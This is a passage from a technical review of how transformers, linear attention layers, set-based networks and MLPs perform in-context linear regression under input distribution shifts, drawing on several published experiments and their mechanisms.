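In their other tests, Garg and colleagues kept the total variance at 20 and changed only how it was spread across directions. For the skewed covariance, they made the i-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/i² and chose the axes at random for each prompt. The largest variance is then 12.5, the smallest is 0.03, and κ is 400.

The transformer matched OLS for the first ten examples. After that its error levelled off, while OLS's error kept falling to zero. On 40-example prompts with this covariance, the formula gives an error for the linear layer that is 36 times the zero predictor's, and almost all of that error comes from the widest direction.

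The plateau has two possible causes. The ten widest directions hold 97% of the variance, so the transformer may have learned those and missed the rest, as an iterative solver would if it stopped early. Or it may make a small error along the widest direction, where the inputs have a much larger variance than in training. The total error doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The transformer did better when Garg and colleagues drew the inputs from a random ten-dimensional subspace, with a variance of 2 in each direction within it. On 40-example prompts, its error was 0.00057, about the same as on ordinary prompts. A linear self-attention layer would have a relative error of 0.57.

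The training curriculum could have helped here. To speed up learning, Garg and colleagues began with inputs that varied in only five coordinates and added one coordinate every 2,000 steps, so the network had already trained on inputs confined to lower-dimensional subspaces, though only ones aligned with the coordinate axes. But they also trained a 20-dimensional model without this curriculum and found no qualitative difference in accuracy or robustness.

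### Model size and random seeds

Garg and colleagues repeated the tests with networks of 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters and with inputs of 10 to 50 dimensions. Larger networks usually had much lower errors on skewed inputs, even where they improved little on ordinary prompts. On scaled inputs, errors showed no clear trend with network size.

Three copies of the standard network, trained from different random seeds, had similar errors on ordinary prompts. Their errors differed widely on scaled inputs, even with d = 10, and differed on skewed inputs from about d = 30 upward. This fits the earlier argument that training prompts barely constrain how a flexible model handles unfamiliar covariances. It also means that a result from a single trained network is weak evidence about scaled inputs.

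### Training on random covariances

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2-style models with their linear layer. They trained six models with d = 20, using prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. Three trained on inputs with identity covariance, and three on inputs with the random exponential variances from the earlier example. The test prompts had either identity covariance or new exponential variances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, which scales the inputs by 1, 2 or 3. Each test used 64 covariances and 64 prompts per covariance.

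The transformers trained on identity covariance succeeded when the input variances were drawn from an exponential distribution at the original scale, even though the largest of 20 such variances averages 3.6, compared with 1 in training. On long prompts of this kind, the linear layer trained on identity covariance had three times the error of always predicting zero. The transformers failed at scales of 4 and 9.

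The models trained on random covariances did better at the larger scales, but still did worse than OLS at a scale of 9. For comparison, a linear layer trained on the same variances has relative errors of 0.33, 6.3 and 43 at the three scales. Longer training prompts also reduced the transformers' errors when the test prompts were no longer than the training prompts.

The improvement at a scale of 4 goes beyond interpolation. The sum of the 20 variances in a training prompt averages about 20, with a standard deviation of 4.5. At a scale of 4 the sum is about 80, which essentially never occurs in training. About 2% of individual directions in training have a variance above 4, so training included some high-variance directions but not prompts in which most directions have high variance.

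In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) used a similar remedy with d = 8. Their transformer predicts a noisy label and the uncertainty of that prediction. For each training prompt, they drew eight variances uniformly between 0 and 2. They tested the transformer on four covariances, each with at least one variance outside that range. The last column gives the long-prompt error of a linear layer trained on the same variances, relative to the zero predictor and excluding noise in the query's label.

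| Test covariance | Variances | Linear layer, relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 4I | 4 in every direction | 2.8 |
| diag(8/i) | from 8 down to 1 | 7.5 |
| diag(8/i), randomly rotated | from 8 down to 1 | 7.5 |
| diag(8/i²) | from 8 down to 0.125 | 12 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the varied training works under these shifts. The rotated case is especially relevant because all the training covariances were diagonal, so correlated inputs were new to the model. But their discussion is qualitative, which makes it better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

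### What broader training costs

Hill and colleagues changed only the scale of the inputs, multiplying them by factors from 0.5 to 10, and measured the error on the last position of a 40-example prompt. For a transformer trained at a single scale, the error grew rapidly as the factor moved away from 1. Some of that growth comes from the labels, which scale with the inputs, so at a factor of 10 the squared error of always predicting zero is 100 times larger. But the error of OLS stayed flat. A transformer trained on factors of 1, 2 and 3 had much smaller errors on unfamiliar scales than the one trained at a single scale.

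Naim and colleagues measured how much broader training reduces accuracy on a simpler problem, straight lines a + bx with a single number x as input. In training, they drew inputs and coefficients uniformly between −r and r. In testing, the inputs stayed between −1 and 1 while the range of the coefficients grew. The entries are mean squared errors, with the zero predictor's error added for comparison.

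| Training range r | Test coefficients up to 1 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 4.3 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |
| Zero predictor | 0.44 | 11 | 44 |

Widening the range from 1 to 10 cuts the error on large coefficients by a factor of more than 50, but raises the error on small coefficients from almost nothing to 29% of the zero predictor's error. The single linear layer showed a similar trade-off because it has only one matrix A, but a transformer has enough capacity in principle to handle both cases.

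The squared-error loss probably explains much of the error on small prompts. With r = 100, the average squared label in training is about 11 million. An error of 2,200 is 0.02% of that, so removing it would barely lower the training loss, although it makes the predictions useless for small prompts. Naim and colleagues also decline to treat this row as evidence of an architectural limit. Dividing each prompt's error by the size of its labels in the loss might reduce the problem.

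### Directions that training left out

Garg and colleagues trained a model on all 20 dimensions and tested it on ten, and it succeeded. Hill and colleagues trained on ten and tested on the other ten or on all 20, and their model failed, as described earlier. The two results are compatible because a transformer can ignore directions it has learned to use but doesn't extend its procedure to directions absent in training.

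Neither longer training nor weight decay helped. Hill and colleagues also tried subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions for the task vectors, which led to similar failures. When they shifted the inputs gradually by mixing the two kinds, the error rose steadily with the share from the unfamiliar subspace. The transformer doesn't appear to run OLS on the familiar part of each input and ignore the rest, because its errors didn't match the predictions they computed for that procedure.

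Hill and colleagues recorded the network's internal vectors at the input positions, just before the final layer turns them into predictions. For each prompt, they found the directions in which these vectors varied most. The two main directions were almost the same across familiar prompts but changed from prompt to prompt when the prompts came from the unfamiliar subspace. Hill and colleagues call the stable pattern a spectral signature.

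A simple statistical test for the signature accepted 94% of familiar prompts and 19% of prompts from the unfamiliar subspace. For a model trained on all 20 dimensions, it accepted 91% and 93% respectively, so the difference depends on the training data, not the subspaces. The signature also matters for the output. When Hill and colleagues kept only the part of each vector along the two main directions, the mean squared change in the predictions was about 0.2, compared with a label variance of 10.

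A user could therefore use the signature to detect an unfamiliar prompt, even when no one knows the right answer. But the signature doesn't explain the failure. Hill and colleagues didn't restore the pattern on an unfamiliar prompt and check whether accuracy returned, so the unstable directions could be a symptom of an error that arises in an earlier layer.

### Predictions that stop growing

Naim and colleagues propose a mechanism. Their models track the correct answer inside the training range, but as inputs move further outside it, the predictions settle at fixed values regardless of the examples in the prompt.

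Part of the explanation is that the predictions of a GPT-2-style network provably can't exceed some fixed number B in size. The network applies layer normalisation to its internal vector before reading out the prediction. This operation first subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. With 256 entries, the result can't be longer than √256 = 16, however long the original vector was. Layer normalisation then applies a learned scale and shift, which keeps the vector's length bounded. Because the readout is continuous, the prediction is bounded too.

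Normalisation inside each block doesn't have this effect, because the network normalises a copy of the vector and adds the result back to the original, which can still grow without limit.

The transformer's predictions are bounded but w·x is not, so the transformer can't be accurate at every scale. The bound also limits its relative error. If the inputs grow by a factor of c, the labels do too, while the prediction stays below B, so the relative error tends to 1 as c grows. The linear layer's relative error grows as c⁴. Under a very large shift, the transformer is therefore about as accurate as always predicting zero, while the linear layer is far worse.

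Naim and colleagues observed this pattern on ten-dimensional inputs whose labels came from a random neural network with one hidden layer. The relative error was 0.23 when each coordinate lay between −1 and 1, as in training. It rose to 0.77 when the range was widened to ±3, and stayed close to 1 on wider ranges. The labelling networks had no bias terms, so tripling an input triples its label. A model that divided the whole prompt by three, made its prediction and multiplied the answer by three would therefore have kept the error at 0.23 on the ±3 range.

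Is the bound the cause of the failure? Naim and colleagues tested this on straight lines by changing the range of the coefficients:

| Model | Coefficients up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 27 |
| Final normalisation removed after training | 434 | 1,239 | 1,676 | 1,558 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 36 |

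Removing the normalisation after training breaks the model, which is unsurprising because the readout had adapted to normalised vectors. The last row is a fairer test because that model was trained without final normalisation. Its output has no such bound, yet its errors grow just as quickly. The bound guarantees failure on very large inputs, but it doesn't explain why accuracy falls as soon as the coefficients double.

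### Attention on very few tokens

The other mechanism Naim and colleagues propose is in the softmax. When one attention score exceeds all the others by Δ, each other token gets at most e^(−Δ) times the largest weight. With 40 tokens and a gap of 5, the leading token gets at least 79% of the total weight. Larger inputs widen the gap, so attention concentrates on a few tokens, as it did in the single softmax head.

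Effective context size measures how widely attention is spread, and is defined as one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. It equals the number of tokens when the weights are equal, and 1 when a single token has all the weight. In the first layer of the model trained on straight lines, it fell to about 1.8 when the query came from a range nine times wider than in training. The labelled inputs were unchanged, so this result concerns query shift. Scaling the whole prompt should concentrate attention even more, because both vectors in each inner product grow.

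Attention is concentrated when the models fail, but interventions on it don't show that concentration causes the failure. Naim and colleagues flattened a trained model's attention weights by raising the temperature. Accuracy didn't recover, and strong flattening increased the error on large shifts. Models trained with a raised temperature from the beginning also failed, as did models with other kinds of attention, including linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate the weights. Concentration may make the errors worse in standard models, but something else is enough to produce the failure.

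A two-layer network with attention but no MLP blocks learned straight lines accurately, and its errors were 0.03, 0.83 and 39 for coefficients up to 2, 3 and 10. The full 12-layer model had similar errors, so MLP blocks aren't necessary for the failure.

### How far the two readings conflict

The studies mostly agree that a transformer is accurate near its training distribution and loses accuracy as the shift grows. Zhang and colleagues call it more robust than a linear layer, while Hill and colleagues, who compare it with OLS, call it a failure. Both descriptions fit the table of scaled inputs. On doubled inputs, the transformer's error is about 1% of the zero predictor's, the linear layer's is more than six times the zero predictor's, and OLS has no error.

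There is disagreement about whether full transformers learn a standard regression algorithm. Scaling the inputs is a poor test of this, because gradient descent with a fixed step size also fails when inputs grow. Scaling the labels is a better test, because OLS, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and the linear attention layer are all linear in the labels, so their predictions scale in proportion to the labels.

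Naim and colleagues ran this test and found that their transformers' predictions grew much more slowly than the labels, with or without final normalisation. When they widened the range of the coefficients instead, the relative error rose from 0.00002 to 0.02 for coefficients up to 2, and to 0.65 for coefficients up to 10. No algorithm on that list behaves this way, which is the strongest evidence that the models don't run any one of them at every scale.

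But the resemblance is close within a limited range. The model that Garg and colleagues trained stayed accurate on task vectors up to three times longer. It may have held up better than Naim and colleagues' model because of its training distribution. Naim and colleagues drew inputs and coefficients from bounded ranges, so no training label exceeded 2 in size. Garg and colleagues drew inputs and task vectors from Gaussian distributions, which have no such cutoff, so training included some labels several times larger than usual.

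The evidence fits a transformer that approximates a regression algorithm over the range of prompts it trained on. Accuracy inside that range doesn't show which algorithm it approximates. Liu and colleagues make a similar point with label noise. On familiar prompts, their transformers estimated the noise level almost as well as the best possible predictor. When the researchers changed the noise level, that predictor adjusted as examples accumulated, but the transformers' estimates diverged from it, especially under large changes and after training on fewer tasks.

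### What makes the full model more robust?

No experiment has isolated the component that makes a full transformer more robust to a new input covariance than a linear layer. Zhang and colleagues' comparison changed depth, softmax, MLP blocks and normalisation at once. Garg and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of heads and the width together. Naim and colleagues removed components one at a time, but they were looking for the cause of the failure, and most of their tests changed the coefficients. A linear layer already handles larger coefficients, so those tests can't identify which component makes a full transformer more robust.

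Given the earlier results, depth alone is unlikely to explain how full transformers handle enlarged inputs, since stacking linear layers trained on one covariance makes their error on doubled inputs much worse. A single softmax head limits the error on very large inputs, but its error stays above that of the zero predictor. Final normalisation provably caps the prediction, but a cap can't account for a relative error of 1% on doubled inputs.

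Normalisation inside the blocks is a more promising candidate. It divides each token's vector by its own spread before attention, which removes much of the information about the input's size. That would protect the model from a change of scale, the shift that damages the linear layer most. It would also hide the size of the labels, which could explain why scaling the labels hurts a transformer but not a linear layer. Testing this would require training the same network with and without the internal normalisation, then changing the input covariance.

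Some of the difference may come from training rather than architecture. The GPT-2-style models learn to predict after every example, so they train on prompts of every length from one example up, while the linear layer in the theorems trains only on full prompts. Short prompts have very uneven sample covariances, and smaller steps work better on them.

The formula gives the size of this effect for the linear layer. With d = 20 and identity covariance, training with equal weight on every prompt length from 1 to 40, instead of only on 40-example prompts, lowers A from 0.66·I to 0.31·I. On 40-example test prompts, this reduces the relative error from 6.3 to 0.85 for doubled inputs and from 42 to 7.2 for tripled ones, but raises it from 0.34 to 0.53 for ordinary inputs. The transformer's errors are still far lower in all three cases, so the training objective can account for only part of its advantage.

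## How do MLPs and set-based learners compare?

A set-based learner averages learned encodings of the examples, so their order can't affect its prediction. It can represent either the linear attention layer's rule or ordinary least squares, and its training determines which one it comes closer to. In both of the main comparisons with transformers, set-based networks failed under a moderate shift in the mean of the inputs, which transformers partly withstood. Neither comparison changed the covariance of the inputs.

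### One form, two rules

The set-based network that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested computes

ψ( ρ( (1/M) Σ φ(x_i, y_i) ), x_q )

Here φ turns one labelled example into a list of numbers. The network averages these lists over the M examples, ρ turns the average into an estimate of the task vector, and ψ combines the estimate with the query. All three functions are MLPs (stacks of fully connected layers). The average works for prompts of any length and doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

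The design is based on a theorem from Deep Sets (Zaheer et al., 2017), which shows that every function of a set can be written as ρ(Σ φ) if the elements come from a countable collection. For real-valued elements, the theorem covers only sets of a fixed size.

The trained linear attention layer is a special case. Let φ(x, y) = xy, so that the average is b. Let ρ multiply b by a fixed matrix A, and let ψ take the inner product with the query. The prediction is then x_qᵀAb, which is the layer's predictor when A = Γ⁻¹.

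For OLS, φ has to output the matrix xxᵀ as well as xy. The averages are then S and b, and ρ computes S⁻¹b. In the hand-worked prompt, the encodings are:

| Example | xy | xxᵀ (rows) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), label 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 0) |
| (1, 1), label 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) |
| Average | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) |

For the query (3, 2), the rule with A = I uses only the middle column and predicts 5.5. The OLS rule uses both columns and predicts 4, the correct label.

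The extra matrix is small relative to the network's layers. For ten-dimensional inputs, xy has 10 entries and xxᵀ has 55 distinct ones, while the networks in these experiments have layers 500 units wide. The inversion in ρ is harder to learn, and training only tests it on the matrices that training prompts produce. With d = 10, identity covariance and 40 examples, the eigenvalues of S mostly lie between about 0.25 and 2.25. Ignoring S would leave a relative error of at least 0.22, so reducing the training error further requires using S. But a mean of 2 in every coordinate produces an eigenvalue of 41, and training doesn't penalize errors at eigenvalues that large.

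An MLP also has to approximate the products in xy and xxᵀ. ReLU layers compute piecewise linear functions, so they can match a product closely over a limited range but not everywhere. If the same constant m is added to every coordinate of every input, the prediction becomes linear in m for large enough m. The squared error therefore grows no faster than m², compared with m⁶ for the linear attention layer. But training doesn't ensure that the slope of the prediction is correct outside the training range.

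### What the best predictor would do

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz work out what a network with unlimited capacity and data should learn. With squared error, the best prediction is the average label given everything in the prompt. Suppose w comes from N(0, R) and the labels have noise of variance σ². The best prediction is then

x_qᵀ (MS + σ²R⁻¹)⁻¹ M b

If R is the identity, this is ridge regression with penalty σ², which becomes OLS as the noise goes to zero. The same formula holds for other distributions of w if the predictor has to be linear in both the query and the labels.

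OLS isn't always the noiseless limit when R differs from the identity. Suppose the two entries of w have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the prompt contains only the input (1, 0) with label 2. The shortest w that fits is (2, 0), but the best estimate is (2, 1) because the entries are correlated. The two estimates agree once there are enough examples to determine w.

The training covariance Λ doesn't appear in the formula, and the proof doesn't require the inputs to be independent of each other. A network that followed the formula on every possible prompt would therefore be as robust to covariate shift as ridge regression or OLS.

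However, the theorem describes the best predictor only on the support of the training distribution, the set of prompts that training can produce. The loss doesn't constrain predictions outside it. Gaussian inputs can take any value, but prompts with a strongly shifted mean, like the doubled inputs discussed earlier, are too rare in training to matter. With d = 10 and identity covariance, the probability that the 100 coordinates of ten inputs average 2 or more is below 10⁻⁸⁸.

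Averaging also prevents the set-based network from matching ridge regression exactly. If every example in a prompt is repeated, b and S stay the same but M doubles, so ridge regression shrinks its estimate less. But the network receives the same average, so it gives the same answer. The difference is small on long prompts, and giving ρ the number of examples as an input would remove it.

### Two tests with a shifted mean

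Ahuja and Lopez-Paz compared the two designs under the mean shifts introduced earlier, where every coordinate of the ten-dimensional test inputs has a mean of 2 or 4. They chose prompts that were very rare in training because both models come close to the lowest possible loss on ordinary prompts, so those wouldn't distinguish them.

The design of set-based networks suits the problem, and without a shift they learned to predict from the examples, but less accurately than the transformers. With the mean shifted to 2, the transformers' errors rose more gradually, while the set-based networks' errors became erratic. With the mean shifted to 4, neither kind of model learned from the examples. A model's rank on ordinary prompts didn't predict its rank on shifted ones.

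Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, used the same dimension and the same shifts but reached a more favourable view of set-based networks:

| | Ahuja and Lopez-Paz | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Set-based networks | Depths 4, 5, 10, 17 and 26 | Depth 5 |
| Transformers | 12 and 16 layers | 12 layers, with ordinary or identical positional encodings |
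| Mean of 2 | Transformers degrade more gradually | Set-based network fails; ordinary transformer stays closer to OLS but worsens on long prompts |
| Mean of 4 | Both kinds fail | Set-based network beats the ordinary transformer at every prompt length |

Chen and colleagues trained on prompts of up to 50 examples and tested on up to 100. Even without an input shift, the ordinary transformer became slightly less accurate beyond 50 examples, while the set-based network continued to match OLS in accuracy. They also tested with label noise that was absent in training, which counts as a task shift here.

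The two studies agree about a mean of 2. Their results at a mean of 4 are also compatible, since two models can both fail while one has the smaller error. Chen and colleagues describe the set-based network as being as stable at 4 as at 2, but by their own account it had already lost its ability to learn in context at 2. An error can be stable and still high, as with the zero predictor, whose error is 50 at a mean of 2 and 170 at a mean of 4 regardless of prompt length. When a model's error stays flat and high as the prompt gets longer, the examples aren't helping it.

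The ranking at a mean of 4 may also depend on chance. In the earlier tests by Garg and colleagues, three copies of the same transformer had very different errors on enlarged ten-dimensional inputs. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tried more network sizes, so their finding that both designs fail is somewhat more secure than their finding that one fails less.

### Is order invariance the explanation?

Chen and colleagues attribute the set-based network's advantage to what they call ICL invariance, meaning that reordering the examples in a prompt never changes the model's prediction. The best possible predictor has this property, and so does any network that averages over examples. An ordinary transformer doesn't, partly because it gives each token a positional encoding, a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence.

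To test the idea, Chen and colleagues trained a transformer with the same encoding at every position. Without a shift, it was more accurate than the set-based network. As the mean rose, it stayed more accurate than both the set-based network and the ordinary transformer, and they describe its performance as competitive with OLS and ridge regression. The two transformers differ only in their positional encodings, so this is good evidence that ordinary encodings reduce accuracy under these shifts.

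This comparison is weaker evidence that order invariance makes a model robust. The linear attention layer is exactly order-invariant, but its error becomes enormous when the mean shifts. The set-based network is also exactly order-invariant, yet the ordinary transformer outperformed it at a mean of 2. Chen and colleagues leave open why a transformer with identical encodings generalises better than a set-based network.

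The modified transformer isn't fully invariant either. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so its position in the sequence still affects the computation. The network also needs some positional information, because the format that Garg and colleagues introduced puts inputs and labels in separate tokens, and the network couldn't match labels to inputs without knowing their order.

GPT-2 learns a separate encoding for each position, so training on prompts of at most 50 examples leaves the later encodings untrained. Using the same encoding at every position removes that problem. This simpler explanation could account for the improvement on prompts of 51 to 100 examples, but not on shorter ones.

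### A shifted mean is not a changed covariance

A shifted mean affects the linear attention layer in the same way as a changed covariance, but the two shifts can affect other models differently. Once each prompt is centred by subtracting its averages, prompts from N(μ, I) and N(0, I) have the same distribution. Any model trained on centred prompts would therefore be as accurate at a mean of 4 as at a mean of 0, but centring might not reduce its error on inputs with a new covariance.

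This makes it risky to apply the rankings above to covariance shift. As described earlier, pairs of softmax heads can learn to subtract the prompt's average while keeping the training covariance in their weights. If this centring is why the transformers did better at a mean of 2, their advantage wouldn't carry over to inputs whose covariance changes while their mean stays at zero, a case neither study tested.

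### Larger coefficients

The linear attention layer handles longer task vectors, as would a set-based network that computed xy exactly, but Naim and colleagues found that a trained set-based network does not. Their network had two four-layer MLPs and no attention or normalisation. They used the straight-line test from the previous section, with training coefficients between −1 and 1. The table gives mean squared errors for this network, the standard transformer and the zero predictor.

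| Model | Coefficients up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based network | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 42 |
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 27 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Zero predictor | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11 | 44 |

The set-based network is very accurate on coefficients in the training range but hardly better than the zero predictor on coefficients ten times larger. So it learned to approximate multiplication only within the training range. Removing attention and normalisation therefore doesn't prevent the failure.

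In the hybrid model, a transformer sees only the inputs and produces 16 features for each one. Ridge regression then fits the labels to those features, plus a constant. The labels enter only through this fit, so doubling them doubles the prediction, and the relative error stays at about 0.2% across the table. This robustness to larger labels doesn't necessarily extend to shifted inputs, because a trained network still produces the features. Naim and colleagues compared these two models only under larger coefficients and tested neither under an input shift.

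Set-based designs can still be efficient on inputs from the training distribution. *DeepOSets* (Chiu, Hong and Braga-Neto, 2024) restricts ψ to an inner product between an encoding of the examples and an encoding of the query. In one comparison on one-dimensional inputs, its network of 72,000 weights had a tenth of the error of a transformer with 22 million weights. It answered a query in 0.087 milliseconds, compared with 7.11 for the transformer, and it can reuse its encoding of the examples for further queries. It was also more accurate than the transformer when the test labels were noisy. These regression tests used one- and five-dimensional inputs from the training distribution, so they don't measure robustness to an input shift.

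### MLPs that read the whole prompt

A plain MLP receives the prompt as one long list of numbers. It has separate weights for each example's place in the list, so it has to learn during training that all examples play the same role. An MLP-Mixer is more structured, alternating between combining the numbers within each example and combining each feature across examples.

*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) compared both designs with transformers given the same amount of training computation. With eight-dimensional inputs, eight examples and slightly noisy labels, all three came close to the error of the best ridge regression with enough computation. The transformers were somewhat better when computation was limited.

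The designs differed more clearly in how they handled prompt length. The plain MLP failed to learn from prompts with more than 26 examples, and its error approached that of always predicting zero. The Mixer stayed close to the best possible error even on very long prompts, so attention isn't necessary for using many examples.

Tong and Pehlevan drew all their regression inputs from N(0, I), in both training and testing, and varied only the task vectors. When training used a small pool of task vectors, all three designs memorised the pool. With a larger pool, they switched to ridge-like predictions that also worked on new vectors. The transformer made this switch at a slightly smaller pool size than the other two.

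They did change the inputs in a classification task, in which the model sees five points on a circle and picks the one closest to a query. After training on a circle of radius 1, the plain MLP remained accurate at other radii while the transformer quickly got worse. Changing the radius leaves the correct choice the same, whereas a regression model's output has to grow with the query, so this result doesn't imply that MLPs would cope with rescaled regression inputs. None of the models generalised well when they were trained on points in clockwise order and tested on points in random order.

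In *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (2024), Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues investigated why plain MLPs make poor use of long prompts. They trained a two-layer MLP on eight-dimensional prompts of 5 to 40 examples, padding the shorter ones with zeros. Training on more tasks reduced its error, but adding examples to the prompt did not, and sometimes increased it.

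The remedy was to give the MLP extra features computed from the whole prompt. One of them is x_q·Σ y_i x_i, which is the φ = xy rule with A = I, without the division by M. An MLP given only these features improved with more examples but not with more training tasks. An MLP given the features and the full prompt improved with both.

All inputs again came from N(0, I), which favors this feature because b tends to w only under identity covariance. Under any other covariance, the MLP would have to correct b.

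The other extra features contain some of the information needed to make that correction. Apart from a term that depends only on the query, they equal MSx_q, which gives the sample covariance's effect in the query's direction. Multiplying x_q·b by x_q·x_q and dividing by x_qᵀSx_q would cancel any change in the scale of the example inputs. In the hand-worked prompt, this gives 5.5·13/17 ≈ 4.21, close to the correct 4. Abedsoltan and colleagues didn't test whether a trained MLP makes this correction.

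These differences between architectures need not come from what each can represent. Kratsios and Furuya (2025) prove in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* that MLPs with trainable activation functions can approximate any continuous function of a query and an unordered set of examples. Earlier work had proved the same for transformers. Kratsios and Furuya conclude that the transformer's practical advantage must come from something else, such as how it trains or which solutions it favours.

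Their theorem is about which weights exist, so it involves no training and no test under an input shift. For any compact set of prompts, some weights approximate the target closely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the same weights will work on prompts outside that set. Because a compact set is bounded, any prompt with large enough inputs falls outside it.
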